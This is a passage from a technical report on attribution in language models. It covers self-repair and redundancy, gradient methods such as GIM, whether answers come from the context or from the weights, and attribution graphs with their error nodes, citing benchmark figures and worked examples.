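Masking the first token lowers the output by about 0.003. Masking the second instead has the same effect, and masking both lowers the output to 0. A removal test thus attributes less than 0.01 to the two tokens in total, although together they supplied 0.997. The Shapley value of each token would be 0.498.

A prompt that mentions a name twice can cause this, as can a search assistant that retrieves two articles about the same event.

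### Components that compensate

Redundancy can also appear only after researchers remove part of a model. In GPT-2 small, three attention heads copy the right name to the output in the name task. When researchers ablate them, later heads change their output and partly compensate. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes this as the first known example of self-repair. Two of the later heads normally lower the name's logit. They lower it less when the copying heads are ablated, which accounts for 39% of the repair.

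In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair in a larger model, a Chinchilla with 7 billion parameters, on 1,209 factual prompts. For each layer, they measured how much it added directly to the logit of the model's answer. They then replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how far the logit fell. They expected the fall to be at least as large as the direct contribution, because replacing a layer's output can also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller.

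In one example, overwriting attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Late MLP layers, which often reduce the logit of the leading answer, also reduced it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Self-repair does not require dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages backups. Dropout was a suspected cause, but this model was trained without it.

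A removal test can give the same score to two heads that contributed different amounts. Suppose a head adds 10 to a logit and a later MLP subtracts 7 in response. Removing the head also removes the MLP's response, so the logit falls by 3, which is the head's net contribution. Now suppose the MLP is a backup that does nothing while the head is present but adds 7 when the head is removed. Removing the head again lowers the logit by 3, even though the head supplied all 10 in the intact model. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether responsibility in the backup case belongs to the component that acted or to the ones that would have replaced it.

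In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) extended the tests to single heads, several families of models and ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, they count the 0.3 difference as self-repair. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied widely from token to token. Sometimes removing the head raised the logit.

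Some of the repair comes from normalisation and needs no backup component. Removing a head usually makes the final vector smaller, and normalisation divides by a measure of that vector's size, so the remaining contributions are scaled up. Suppose the logit is 10, the head supplies 2 of it, and removing the head scales up the rest by 5%. The logit becomes $(10 - 2) \times 1.05 = 8.4$, a fall of 1.6 instead of 2. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they caution that the figure is only a rough guide.

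This part of self-repair is a side effect of the intervention. It was strongest when they replaced the head's output with zeros, which changes the vector's size the most. They suggest avoiding zeros or holding the size measure fixed during the ablation. They also note that repair is usually incomplete and that a few components matter far more than the rest, so removal still finds the most important ones. A removal test is likely to misjudge the borderline components.

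### Sharing credit in the backward pass

Edin and colleagues designed Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), a gradient method for sources that mask one another's effects, such as equivalent tokens whose gradients cancel in the softmax. In the three-token example, the gradient for each of the two useful tokens is $0.498 \times 0.003 \approx 0.0017$. Lowering both scores from 5 to 0 would reduce the output from 0.997 to 0.667, a drop of 0.33, but the gradient estimate of that drop is only $2 \times 5 \times 0.0017 = 0.017$.

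GIM runs the model normally but changes the backward pass in three ways. It first divides the attention scores by a temperature of 2 and recomputes the softmax, which flattens the weights. The scores become 2.5, 2.5 and 0, and the weights become 0.480, 0.480 and 0.039. With these weights, the gradient formula gives each useful token $0.480 \times 0.039 \approx 0.019$, and the predicted drop is 0.19. This is still too small, but much closer to 0.33.

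GIM also treats the size measure in normalisation as a constant, which removes the rescaling effect that Rushing and Nanda found. Finally, it halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities computed from the same input. Suppose an input of 3 produces a query of 12 and a key of 15, so their product is 180. Setting the input to zero would lower the product by 180, but gradient times input gives 360 because it counts the input once through the query and again through the key.

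The main test uses a public benchmark for methods that find the connections responsible for a behaviour. It keeps the connections a method ranks highest, overwrites the others with values from a different prompt, and measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The scores below are averages over circuits of different sizes. Choosing connections at random gives an average of 0.27.

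| Task | Model | Gradient only | Integrated gradients | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | GPT-2 | 1.20 | 1.85 | 2.24 |
| Names | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.26 | 1.63 | 2.02 |
| Names | Gemma 2 2B | 1.29 | 3.20 | 3.54 |
| Names | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.85 | 2.08 | 2.54 |
| Arithmetic | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55 | 0.99 | 1.09 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.85 | 1.16 | 2.47 |
| Multiple choice | Gemma 2 2B | 1.49 | 1.64 | 2.52 |
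| Multiple choice | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.65 |
| Science, easy | Gemma 2 2B | 1.08 | 1.53 | 2.36 |
| Science, easy | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 1.04 | 1.39 |
| Science, hard | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.82 | 0.98 | 1.65 |

The benchmark also has results for patching each connection separately, which measures its individual effect exactly. On GPT-2 this did slightly better than GIM (2.30). On Qwen2.5 it did much worse, with 1.21 on names and 0.85 on multiple choice. GIM, which approximates joint effects, therefore beat exact measurements of individual effects in two of the three available comparisons, as we would expect if many connections are redundant.

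Scores above 1 mean that the selected connections favour the right answer more strongly than the whole model does. This happens when a method leaves out connections that oppose the answer, so methods score higher on the benchmark when they get the sign of each connection's effect right. On a second metric, which ignores the sign and measures how closely the circuit matches the full model, GIM and integrated gradients performed about equally.

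GIM had a smaller lead when Edin and colleagues used it to score prompt tokens. In a test that deletes high-scoring tokens, it beat AttnLRP in 17 of 30 combinations of model and dataset, often by a few hundredths, and tied in 4. The temperature step, the part aimed at redundant tokens, seems to matter least. On yes/no questions with Llama 3.2 1B, leaving out this step lowered the score from 0.69 to 0.68, while leaving out the fixed normalisation lowered it to 0.36. Leaving out the temperature step made the result worse in just over half of all the combinations they tried and better in almost a third.

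GIM also assumes that any change to the input would affect all the redundant tokens together. If only one of two identical tokens changes, the output stays the same, and the ordinary gradient is right. GIM's result is better when the question is about the information that both copies carry.

### When the model already knows what the document says

A document can also be redundant with the model's weights. In the function $\min(1, a + b)$, let $a$ be the document and $b$ the same knowledge in the weights. Deleting the document leaves that knowledge in place, so $b$ stays at 1. The output is then 1 whatever the value of $a$, and the document's removal score is zero. Shapley values no longer help. They gave each input 0.5 because each was sometimes absent while the other was tested, but the model's knowledge is never absent.

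In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller give the example of a question about pandas, a Python library for data analysis. A passage in the prompt correctly states that the command `df.append()` works in version 1. If the model learned this in training, deleting the passage leaves the answer unchanged, and the passage gets a low score even though it supports the answer.

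To study this under controlled conditions, they added knowledge to the models' weights through fine-tuning. They collected 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity and gave each one six relevant passages, three from texts used for fine-tuning and three from texts they held back. GPT-4o selected the passages and joined them into a single document. The fine-tuned models had therefore already been trained on the content of three passages and had only the prompt as a source for the other three.

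They tested four attribution methods. ContextCite deletes random sets of passages and fits a linear model to the results. AttriBoT approximates deleting one passage at a time. TracLLM searches through groups of passages, testing what happens when a group is missing and when it is the only one present. TokenShapley compares the model's internal vectors for the answer with those for the context.

After fine-tuning, the scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM shifted lower, as they should if the model relied less on the passages. TokenShapley's scores changed only slightly. All four methods ranked the passages in a different order than before. The table shows how closely the rankings before and after fine-tuning agree, on a scale where 1 means the same order and the top ranks count most.

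| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| TokenShapley | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| AttriBoT | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| TracLLM | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

Two random orders of six passages would score about 0.32 on this measure, so some of these rankings kept almost nothing of the original order. It is less clear that the new knowledge caused the change, because fine-tuning alters a model in many ways and the experiment has no control models trained on unrelated text.

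Trinh and colleagues then tested whether the scores could identify which passages the model had already learned. Their rules labeled a passage "context" if its score was relatively high and "weights" if it was low. The best result was 0.52, against 0.50 for guessing. Changing the threshold did not help, since the AUROC was about 0.5 for all four methods on the two smaller models.

Redundancy may explain this failure. The test includes only questions that the fine-tuned model answers correctly without any passages, so deleting a held-back passage should make as little difference as deleting one from the training texts. The labels record where each passage came from, not which source the model used. The experiment therefore shows that attribution scores can't identify passages the model has seen, but it doesn't measure how often they point to the wrong source for an answer.

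Passages were redundant with one another even before fine-tuning. In the original Qwen3 32B, the passage that ContextCite ranked first alone recovered 57% of the accuracy gained from the full document, but removing it lost only 7% of the gain. Chen and colleagues found the same contrast between restoring and removing inside GPT-2.

### What a low score for a document can mean

A low score can therefore mean that a passage is irrelevant, that another passage repeats it, or that the model learned the same information in training. A system that discards low-scoring passages could throw away the evidence a user needs to check the answer.

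These methods are supposed to measure how a passage affects the output, so a score near zero is accurate if deleting the passage has no effect. Trinh and colleagues argue instead that a passage which supports an answer should keep its score whether or not the model has learned the same fact. But a low score shouldn't be read as a judgement on whether the passage supports the answer. Worledge and colleagues would call a passage that supports the answer without affecting it corroborative but not contributive.

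One check is to ask the question without the document. If the model still answers correctly, its weights were sufficient, but it may have taken the answer from the document when the document was there. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that adding context suppresses in-weight knowledge even when the context is irrelevant. It cites earlier work in which, in over 60% of such cases, six models disregarded an answer they had learned.

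### Fine-tuning as a substitute for pretraining

Trinh and colleagues used fine-tuning because the developers of these models have not published their training data, so nobody outside can be sure which facts the models saw. Fine-tuning gives some control over this, but the original models already had a good deal of the material in their weights. Without any passages, Llama 3 8B answered 42.2% of the questions correctly before fine-tuning and Qwen3 8B answered 53.8%, while guessing among four options would give 25%. After fine-tuning, they scored 76.6% and 96.8%.

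The models may also have learned the answers to the test questions rather than the content of the passages. In the formal definition of the source test, both the questions and the correct answers come from the fine-tuning data, so the models may have trained on the answers directly.

The new knowledge is probably also stored in a different place from knowledge learned in pretraining. Trinh and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additions to some of the matrices. In Llama they adapted only the attention matrices, whereas Geva and colleagues found that early MLP layers were mainly responsible for recalling facts in the models they studied. Pretraining also repeats a well-known fact many times in different wordings, while these texts were used for only three passes. Where the knowledge is stored matters less for methods that delete passages and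 observe the output, because their results depend on whether the model has the knowledge, not on its location. It could matter more for methods that use the model's internal vectors, such as TokenShapley.

### Reading the source from internal activity

A researcher can also look for a trace of the source in the model's activations, without deleting anything. Brink, Boer and Ulmer trained a small classifier, or probe, to do this in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (February 2026).

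The researchers started with 20,000 Wikipedia pages and used three kinds of prompt to ask three models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, for names mentioned on them. If a model could recall a name, they removed it from the passage so that the model had to complete the text from its weights. If it couldn't, they left the name in so that the model had to read it. This produced 24,000 to 27,000 examples per model.

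The main probe takes the model's vector $h_\ell$ from every layer $\ell$ at the first token of the answer, forms a weighted average, and converts it into a probability that the answer came from the weights:

$$\bar{h} = \sum_\ell \alpha_\ell h_\ell \qquad\qquad p = \sigma(w^\top \bar{h} + b)$$

Training sets the layer weights $\alpha_\ell$, the direction $w$ and the constant $b$. The function $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Missed cases and false alarms both lower the F1 scores in the table, and a perfect score is 1.

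| Test | Source the probe should name | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New Wikipedia passages | Either | F1 of 0.91–0.92 |
| SQuAD questions with their passage, answer not known beforehand | Context | 92–99.6% correct |
| WebQuestions, no passage | Weights | 95.5–99.6% correct |
| Known fact with an irrelevant passage | Weights | 92% correct |
| Known fact with the answer's words in an unrelated passage | Weights | 72.4% correct |
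| Passage that contradicts what the model knows | Whichever answer the model gave | F1 of 0.77–0.81 |

On the Wikipedia passages, F1 rose to as much as 0.96 when the probe used the last token of the name and had an extra nonlinear layer. Some of this success comes from wording, because well-known names tend to appear in different kinds of sentence from obscure ones. A classifier given only the text reached 0.65–0.67.

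The probe's results on SQuAD and WebQuestions are almost perfect, but a probe that only detected whether a passage was present would also do well, because every SQuAD item in the test has a passage and no WebQuestions item does. The test with irrelevant passages is better evidence, since the probe still identified the weights as the source in 92% of cases.

Accuracy fell when the unrelated passage contained the answer's exact words. The probe with the extra layer did little better than chance (54.1%), so it had probably learned to look for repeated names. The simpler probe's 72.4% is harder to interpret because Brink and colleagues did not verify that each passage was irrelevant. A model can copy a name from an unrelated text, so some of the apparent errors may be correct.

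The probe also performed poorly on subjects missing from its training data. On contradictory passages about companies and their products, F1 was 0.37 for Mistral 7B, 0.54 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.63 for Qwen2.5 7B. An older probe, trained on contradictions, reached 0.76 on the same Qwen questions. Every model needs its own probe, and retraining the model often means retraining the probe. The probe only distinguishes between context and weights, so it can't identify which of several documents supplied an answer.

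When the passage and the weights both contained the answer, the probe classified the context as the source 87.1% of the time. Brink and colleagues take this to mean that models usually read the answer from the passage even when they know it. Nobody has checked this prediction, since these cases have no independent record of the true source and the probe was trained only on examples with one available source. If the probe is right, the passage usually supplied the answer, but deleting it would change little because the model would use its weights instead, as with the attention head that has a backup.

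## How much of the computation inside a model has no named source?

A removal test or a probe can suggest that an answer came from the weights, but neither shows how the model computed it. Attribution graphs can show some of the intermediate steps, and researchers can use the error nodes in these graphs to measure how much of the computation is missing from the trace.

### From neurons to features

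Neurons would be the simplest units for such a graph, but many of them respond to several unrelated concepts, as Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) explain in *Circuit Tracing*. One likely reason is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many neurons.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network, a transcoder, to imitate the model's MLPs using a much larger set of units that are rarely active. These units are the features. In their cross-layer version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

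$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\big) \qquad\qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ is the activity of the features there, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the imitation of the MLP's output. JumpReLU sets a feature to zero unless its input passes a threshold. Training reduces the difference between the imitation and the real output, with a penalty for active features. The penalty keeps few enough features active that a person can look up the texts that activate each one and label it.

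The largest transcoder trained on an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest one trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

Some transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) searched 13 open transcoders for features whose input and output weights both pointed in nearly the same direction as those of one neuron. In eight of the transcoders, such features made up 48–59% of the active features in the later half of the model. Transcoder features represented narrow concepts, such as particular two-word phrases, better than neurons did. For 76% of the phrases tested on one model, the best-matching feature responded most strongly to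 a text containing the phrase, while the figure for neurons was close to zero.

### Swapping the features in

The simplest way to test a transcoder is to replace the MLPs with it and run the resulting "replacement model." The largest replacement model for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the match would probably be higher on ordinary text. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports a similar result for GPT-2 small, with 59% token accuracy and 79 active features per token.

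Small errors add up in a replacement model because each layer receives slightly wrong input from the layers below. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a *local* replacement model. They run the original model, measure the features' error at each layer and token, and add that error back as a fixed vector. They also hold the attention weights and normalisation denominators at their values from the original run.

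The local replacement model is built to give exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt, however good or bad the features are, so the match is not evidence that the features explain the output.

### Tracing an acronym

One of their prompts is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". The graph has nodes for the prompt tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible output tokens. Each link shows how much one node directly adds to another.

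Freezing attention and normalisation makes the direct links between features linear. Once the attention weights are fixed, a head's output is linear in the value vectors it adds up. Normalisation is also linear once the size it divides by is fixed. The remaining nonlinearity, in the MLPs, is inside the features. So if a feature becomes twice as active, its direct contribution to the input of any later feature doubles.

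The weight of the link from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(d_s^{\ell}\big)^{\top} J_{\ell}\, e_t$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of the source, $d_s^{\ell}$ is the vector it writes at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the direction the target reads. The matrix $J_{\ell}$ describes how the frozen attention heads and the residual stream carry a vector from the source's position to the target's.

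Suppose a "Digital" feature has an activity of 3, and a head at the last token attends to "Digital" with a weight of 0.5. The head transforms the feature's vector, and the dot product of the result with the input direction of a "say D" feature is 0.8. If this is the only route, the link between the two features has a weight of $3 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 = 1.2$. If the other links into "say D" add up to 1, its total input is 2.2. A feature's incoming links always sum to its input before the threshold, so this step has no completeness residual.

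In the real graph, three main paths start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each word activates features that promote its first letter in the right position, and these activate a feature for "DAG". Other features detect that the text is inside an acronym.

Ameisen and colleagues checked the paths by changing groups of features in the original model. Reversing the sign of the "Digital" or the "Analytics" features weakened a later group that promotes "DA". Setting features to zero often didn't change the output enough, so they had to reverse them, sometimes by a large factor. They suspect that the features capture only part of each mechanism.

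A broader check on 20 prompts found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence of one feature on another in the graph and the effect of ablating the first feature in the model. One layer after a change, the local replacement model responded much like the original model, but the differences grew over further layers.

### Where the trace stops

An error node holds the fixed vector that corrects the features' error at one layer and token. It has links to later nodes but none from earlier ones. The model computed the activity missing from the features from its input, but the graph doesn't show how, so every trace that reaches an error node ends there.

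In one case, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a prompt that asked for malware and had scrambled spelling and capital letters. Features related to refusal were active at the start of its reply, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace the refusal back to anything in the request. They note that the text was very unlike typical prompts, on which transcoders imitate the model better.

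An error node shows where named features run out, but not whether the missing activity has a structure that better features could describe.

### The two scores on a small graph

The replacement and completeness scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define both exactly in *Cross-Layer TopK*. They divide each link's absolute value by the total for all links into the same node, so the shares entering a node sum to 1. To find one node's influence on another, they multiply the shares along each path between them and add up the results, as in CAGE.

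Consider a graph with one prompt token, two features and two error nodes:

| Node | Incoming links | Share not from errors | Influence on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | +4 from feature B, −1 from error 2 | 0.80 | 1 (by definition) |
| Feature B | +3 from feature A, +1 from error 1 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Feature A | +2 from the prompt token | 1.00 | 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60 |

The replacement score is the influence of the prompt tokens on the output. Here the only path runs from the token through A and B, so the score is

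$$1.00 \times 0.75 \times 0.80 = 0.60$$

The other 0.40 comes from the errors. Error 2 contributes 0.20 directly, and error 1 contributes $0.25 \times 0.80 = 0.20$ through feature B.

The completeness score is an average of the shares in the third column, weighted by the influences in the fourth:

$$\frac{1 \times 0.80 + 0.80 \times 0.75 + 0.60 \times 1.00}{1 + 0.80 + 0.60} = \frac{2.0}{2.4} \approx 0.83$$

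The same graph therefore has a completeness score of 83% and a replacement score of 60%. The completeness score counts feature B as an explanation of the output even though a quarter of B's own input is unexplained. The replacement score is the better measure of how much of an output we can trace back to the prompt.

### Longer paths lose more

Ameisen and colleagues report completeness and replacement scores for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". With cross-layer features, completeness was 0.80 and replacement was 0.61. With separate transcoders for each layer, completeness was almost the same (0.78), but replacement fell to 0.37.

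Path length can explain such a difference. If errors supply 15% of the input at every step, a two-step path preserves $0.85^2 = 0.72$ of the influence and a four-step path preserves 0.52. On a prompt about countries and their capitals, the average path was 2.3 steps with cross-layer features and 3.7 with per-layer ones. One path in the per-layer graph passed through seven Copenhagen features in a row. The cross-layer graph merged these into features at the first layer.

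The shorter, cross-layer graph is easier to read but may be less faithful. In the per-layer graph, features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other over several layers, which the cross-layer graph doesn't show. If this reinforcement also happens in the original model, the higher replacement score comes partly from shortcuts that the model doesn't use. Shabalin and Piotrowski found preliminary evidence for this concern in transcoders for two small models. The more a feature relied on its cross-layer outputs, the less it resembled any neuron in the model.

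### Scores for open models

Several groups published scores for open models in 2026. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on two small models. Zhuo and colleagues trained one on Qwen3-8B-Base and averaged its scores over 100 prompts. Shabalin and Piotrowski report median replacement scores for per-layer transcoders.

| Model | Type of transcoder | Replacement | Completeness | Source |
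|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B | Cross-layer | About 0.8 | About 0.95 | Draye and colleagues |
| Qwen3 8B Base | Cross-layer | 0.62 | 0.90 | Zhuo and colleagues |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Per-layer | 0.66 | Not given | Shabalin and Piotrowski |
| Gemma 3 1B | Per-layer | 0.62 | Not given | Shabalin and Piotrowski |
| Gemma 3 4B | Per-layer | 0.56 | Not given | Shabalin and Piotrowski |
| Gemma 3 12B | Per-layer | 0.50 | Not given | Shabalin and Piotrowski |
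| Gemma 3 27B | Per-layer | 0.49 | Not given | Shabalin and Piotrowski |
| Qwen3 8B | Per-layer | 0.49 | Not given | Shabalin and Piotrowski |
| Qwen3 14B | Per-layer | 0.40 | Not given | Shabalin and Piotrowski |

By this measure, between about 20% and 60% of the influence on the output starts at error nodes. The groups used different prompts and training methods, so small differences between rows mean little. The decline within the Gemma 3 family is more informative. Its transcoders have the same number of features for every model size, so the decline may occur because larger models need more features.

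Adding features to a transcoder slowly reduces the variation it leaves unexplained. Zhuo and colleagues' transcoder left an average of 27% of the variation in MLP outputs unexplained. The middle layers were the worst, with over 40% unexplained in layers 15–19 of 36 when every layer had the same number of active features. Letting the transcoder choose how to divide the active features among layers lowered the unexplained share by 1.3–1.6 percentage points. Doubling the number of features active at once cut the unexplained variation by about 9%, and doubling the total number of features cut it by about 11%. At that rate, halving the unexplained variation would take about 76 times as many features, although Zhuo and colleagues tested only a fourfold range.

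### What the scores count as explained

A graph can also score higher because it includes more features. Zhuo and colleagues compared one transcoder that left 32% of the variation unexplained but had a replacement score of 0.589 with another that left only 28% unexplained and scored 0.577. They attribute the first transcoder's higher score to its having more active features, 452 per token compared with 360.

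Shabalin and Piotrowski point out that a graph containing all the MLP neurons would have a replacement score of 1. It would have no error nodes, but it would be far too large to read, and many of its nodes would have no clear meaning. Part of the unexplained share therefore comes from keeping the graph small enough to understand.

The scores also count every feature as explained, even if nobody can say what it represents. In a graph for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Ameisen and colleagues grouped several features under his name, including one that responds more strongly to the word "synergy". While studying addition, they at first thought a feature represented sums ending in 5, but it actually detects a 6 and a 9 being added. When they compared twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", no feature was active on all twelve, so even a seemingly obvious label like "say 'during'"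 was too broad.

Goodfire could compare its features with neurons from earlier research. Those neurons help GPT-2 small complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year, and their effect depends on the starting year. The highest-ranked feature for the answer "18" promoted large numbers in general and could favour 62 even when the war began in 1790. A graph can assign much of the credit to such a feature without showing how the model compares the two years.

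Most of these scores come from correct predictions. Zhuo and colleagues and Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only short prompts on which the model predicted the right next token, and excluded tokens that already appeared in the prompt. The unexplained share could be quite different for wrong answers or for text copied from a document.

### What pruning discards

A full graph can have millions of links even for a short prompt, so researchers remove most of it before reading it. By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the links responsible for about 98% of the influence in the reduced graph. These cuts typically leave a tenth of the nodes and one link in 500, and lower completeness by about 20%.

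On another acronym prompt, keeping fewer nodes lowered the completeness score, with discarded nodes counted as errors. The score was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with the 55 nodes left by the default setting, and 0.58 with the 27 left by a stricter one.

The open-source tool *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) uses the same default thresholds and includes at most 7,500 feature nodes unless the user changes the limit. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) applied this limit because larger graphs are hard to fit in memory and the remaining features are unlikely to matter.

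Published diagrams usually show even less. Ameisen and colleagues merge similar features by hand and often leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that detect a mathematics problem. They deliberately don't score these diagrams. A source missing from a diagram may therefore still be in the full graph, and a researcher can recover it by pruning less. Pruning less doesn't reveal the sources of error nodes, because these nodes have no incoming links even in the full graph.

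Attribution graphs also leave out inactive features by default. This matters when the model's answer depends on suppressing a feature, as in the circuit that stops Haiku from declining to answer questions about familiar names.

### Why the model looked there

In the acronym graph, "National" has almost no influence on "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects where the attention heads look. The prompt already contains the "N", so the model has to continue from the second word of the name. Because the attention weights are frozen, the graph includes the information that the heads copy from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but omits any influence that directed the heads to those words.

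A simpler example is the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph shows a strong link from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but not that the head attended to that token because it followed "Aunt".

The problem is worse when the task consists mostly of choosing which tokens to attend to. Haiku was asked in which year the Second World War ended and chose option B, 1945. The graph traced this answer to the letter "B" in the list of options but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

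Neither score reflects this gap, because links through frozen attention count as fully explained in both. A graph could have a replacement score of 1 and still omit the step that determined the answer.

### Attributing the attention scores

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a partial remedy. The query and key behind each attention score come from vectors that are approximately sums of features. The score before softmax is therefore a sum over pairs of features, one on the query side and one on the key side:

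$$\text{score} = x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\; v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j + \text{terms with biases and errors}$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the activities of features on the query and key sides, $v_i$ and $v_j$ are their directions, and $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. If a query feature has an activity of 2, a key feature has an activity of 3, and their directions combine through $W_{QK}$ to give 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score.

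Researchers also need to know which heads carried each link. This is difficult with transcoders because a link can skip many layers, and the number of possible routes through the heads grows exponentially with the distance. Kamath and colleagues instead used a sparse autoencoder at every layer to rebuild the residual stream from a small number of features. Each link then spans a single layer, so they can calculate each head's share of it.

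For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the method recovered both parts of the explanation. One set of heads copies information from "Aunt" to "Sally", which marks "Sally" as the name of an aunt. Later, other heads at the second "Aunt" attend to names, and especially to names of aunts or uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the key side, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts.

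They had to do this in roughly 3–10% of the heads. When they froze the attention of the other heads, they needed to do it in fewer than half as many, probably because those other heads otherwise compensated, as in the self-repair experiments.

In the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to features that mark a correct answer. Moving these features to another option could change the model's choice.

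The model was also asked whether a banana is yellow and, in a second version, whether it is red. It answered correctly both times. Different heads carried the information, with one set attending to "banana" when the colour fits and another when it doesn't. The features on "banana" that fed into the answer did not clearly explain the difference. Changing "yellow" features to "red" ones on the query side of these heads was enough to turn "Yes" into "No". A graph with frozen attention would not have explained this, because it combines the contributions of all heads into one link.

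Several gaps remain:

- The method explains the scores, but softmax turns them into weights by comparing positions. A head may look at one word mainly because the others scored low, and researchers still have to search for such cases by hand.
- Kamath and colleagues did not analyse the effect of word order, which probably matters when a text mentions several aunts.
- Links through the MLPs are no longer linear as they were with transcoders, so they may describe only one particular prompt.
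- Error nodes still block some traces. In the multiple-choice example, they hid how the model produced the "correct answer" features from the question.

The evidence also comes from a few case studies, so it is unclear how often the method finds the missing step. In March 2026, Draye and colleagues still listed frozen attention as a limitation of their open-source library. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, now offers graphs for Qwen3-1.7B made with a method from the research group OpenMOSS. These graphs have separate nodes for attention and show which query-side and key-side features contributed to it.

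## Is the unnamed part a property of the model or of the tool?

Error nodes can arise in two ways. The model may contain features that the dictionary (the learned list of features) doesn't include, in which case a larger dictionary should find them. Or the way the dictionary selects features may create the error, in which case a different tool would leave a different error in the same model. The evidence supports each explanation for part of the error.

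The first explanation assumes that a model's whole computation consists of single directions, each with a meaning people can understand. A large enough dictionary of features would then describe the model completely. Lewis Smith (2024) sets out and doubts this assumption in *The 'Strong' Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong*. Smith adds that the directions could exist without many of them matching a concept people would recognise, in which case even a perfect dictionary would contain features that nobody could name.

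### How much of the error is predictable

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation vector $x$ from a few features, and its error is the difference between $x$ and the rebuilt vector. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) tested whether a linear function of $x$ could predict this error.

This helps to tell the explanations apart because features missing from the dictionary should show up in the linear part of the error. Suppose the activation is $3d_1 + 2d_2$, where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are perpendicular directions, and the dictionary contains only $d_1$. The error is $2d_2$, and projecting the activation onto $d_2$ recovers the error for every input. If the dictionary also contains $d_2$ but sets its strength to zero whenever it is below 1, the error is 0.9 at a strength of 0.9 and zero at a strength of 1.1, which no linear function can reproduce.

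Engels and colleagues used public autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted the linear functions to 150,000 activations and tested them on another 97,000. They found that the activation linearly predicts about half of the error vector and over 90% of its size, though results for individual autoencoders ranged from 15% to 72% for the vector and from 70% to 95% for the size. Large and small autoencoders also performed worst on the same tokens.

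When the number of active features stayed the same, larger dictionaries had a smaller linear error. The nonlinear error stayed roughly constant in the middle layers, even when the dictionary grew by several orders of magnitude, and fell slightly in other layers. This suggests that the features a larger dictionary gains were previously part of the linear error, and that growth alone will not remove the nonlinear error. Allowing more features to be active at once did reduce the nonlinear error, but it also makes the explanation longer.

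To test whether the nonlinear part also contains features, they trained a new autoencoder on each part. The one trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variation unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features were about 5 percentage points less interpretable in an automated test. These differences are small, so the nonlinear part may still contain some features. A better method of choosing the strengths of the existing features reduced the total unexplained variation by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged, so a weak encoder is probably not the main cause of the nonlinear part.

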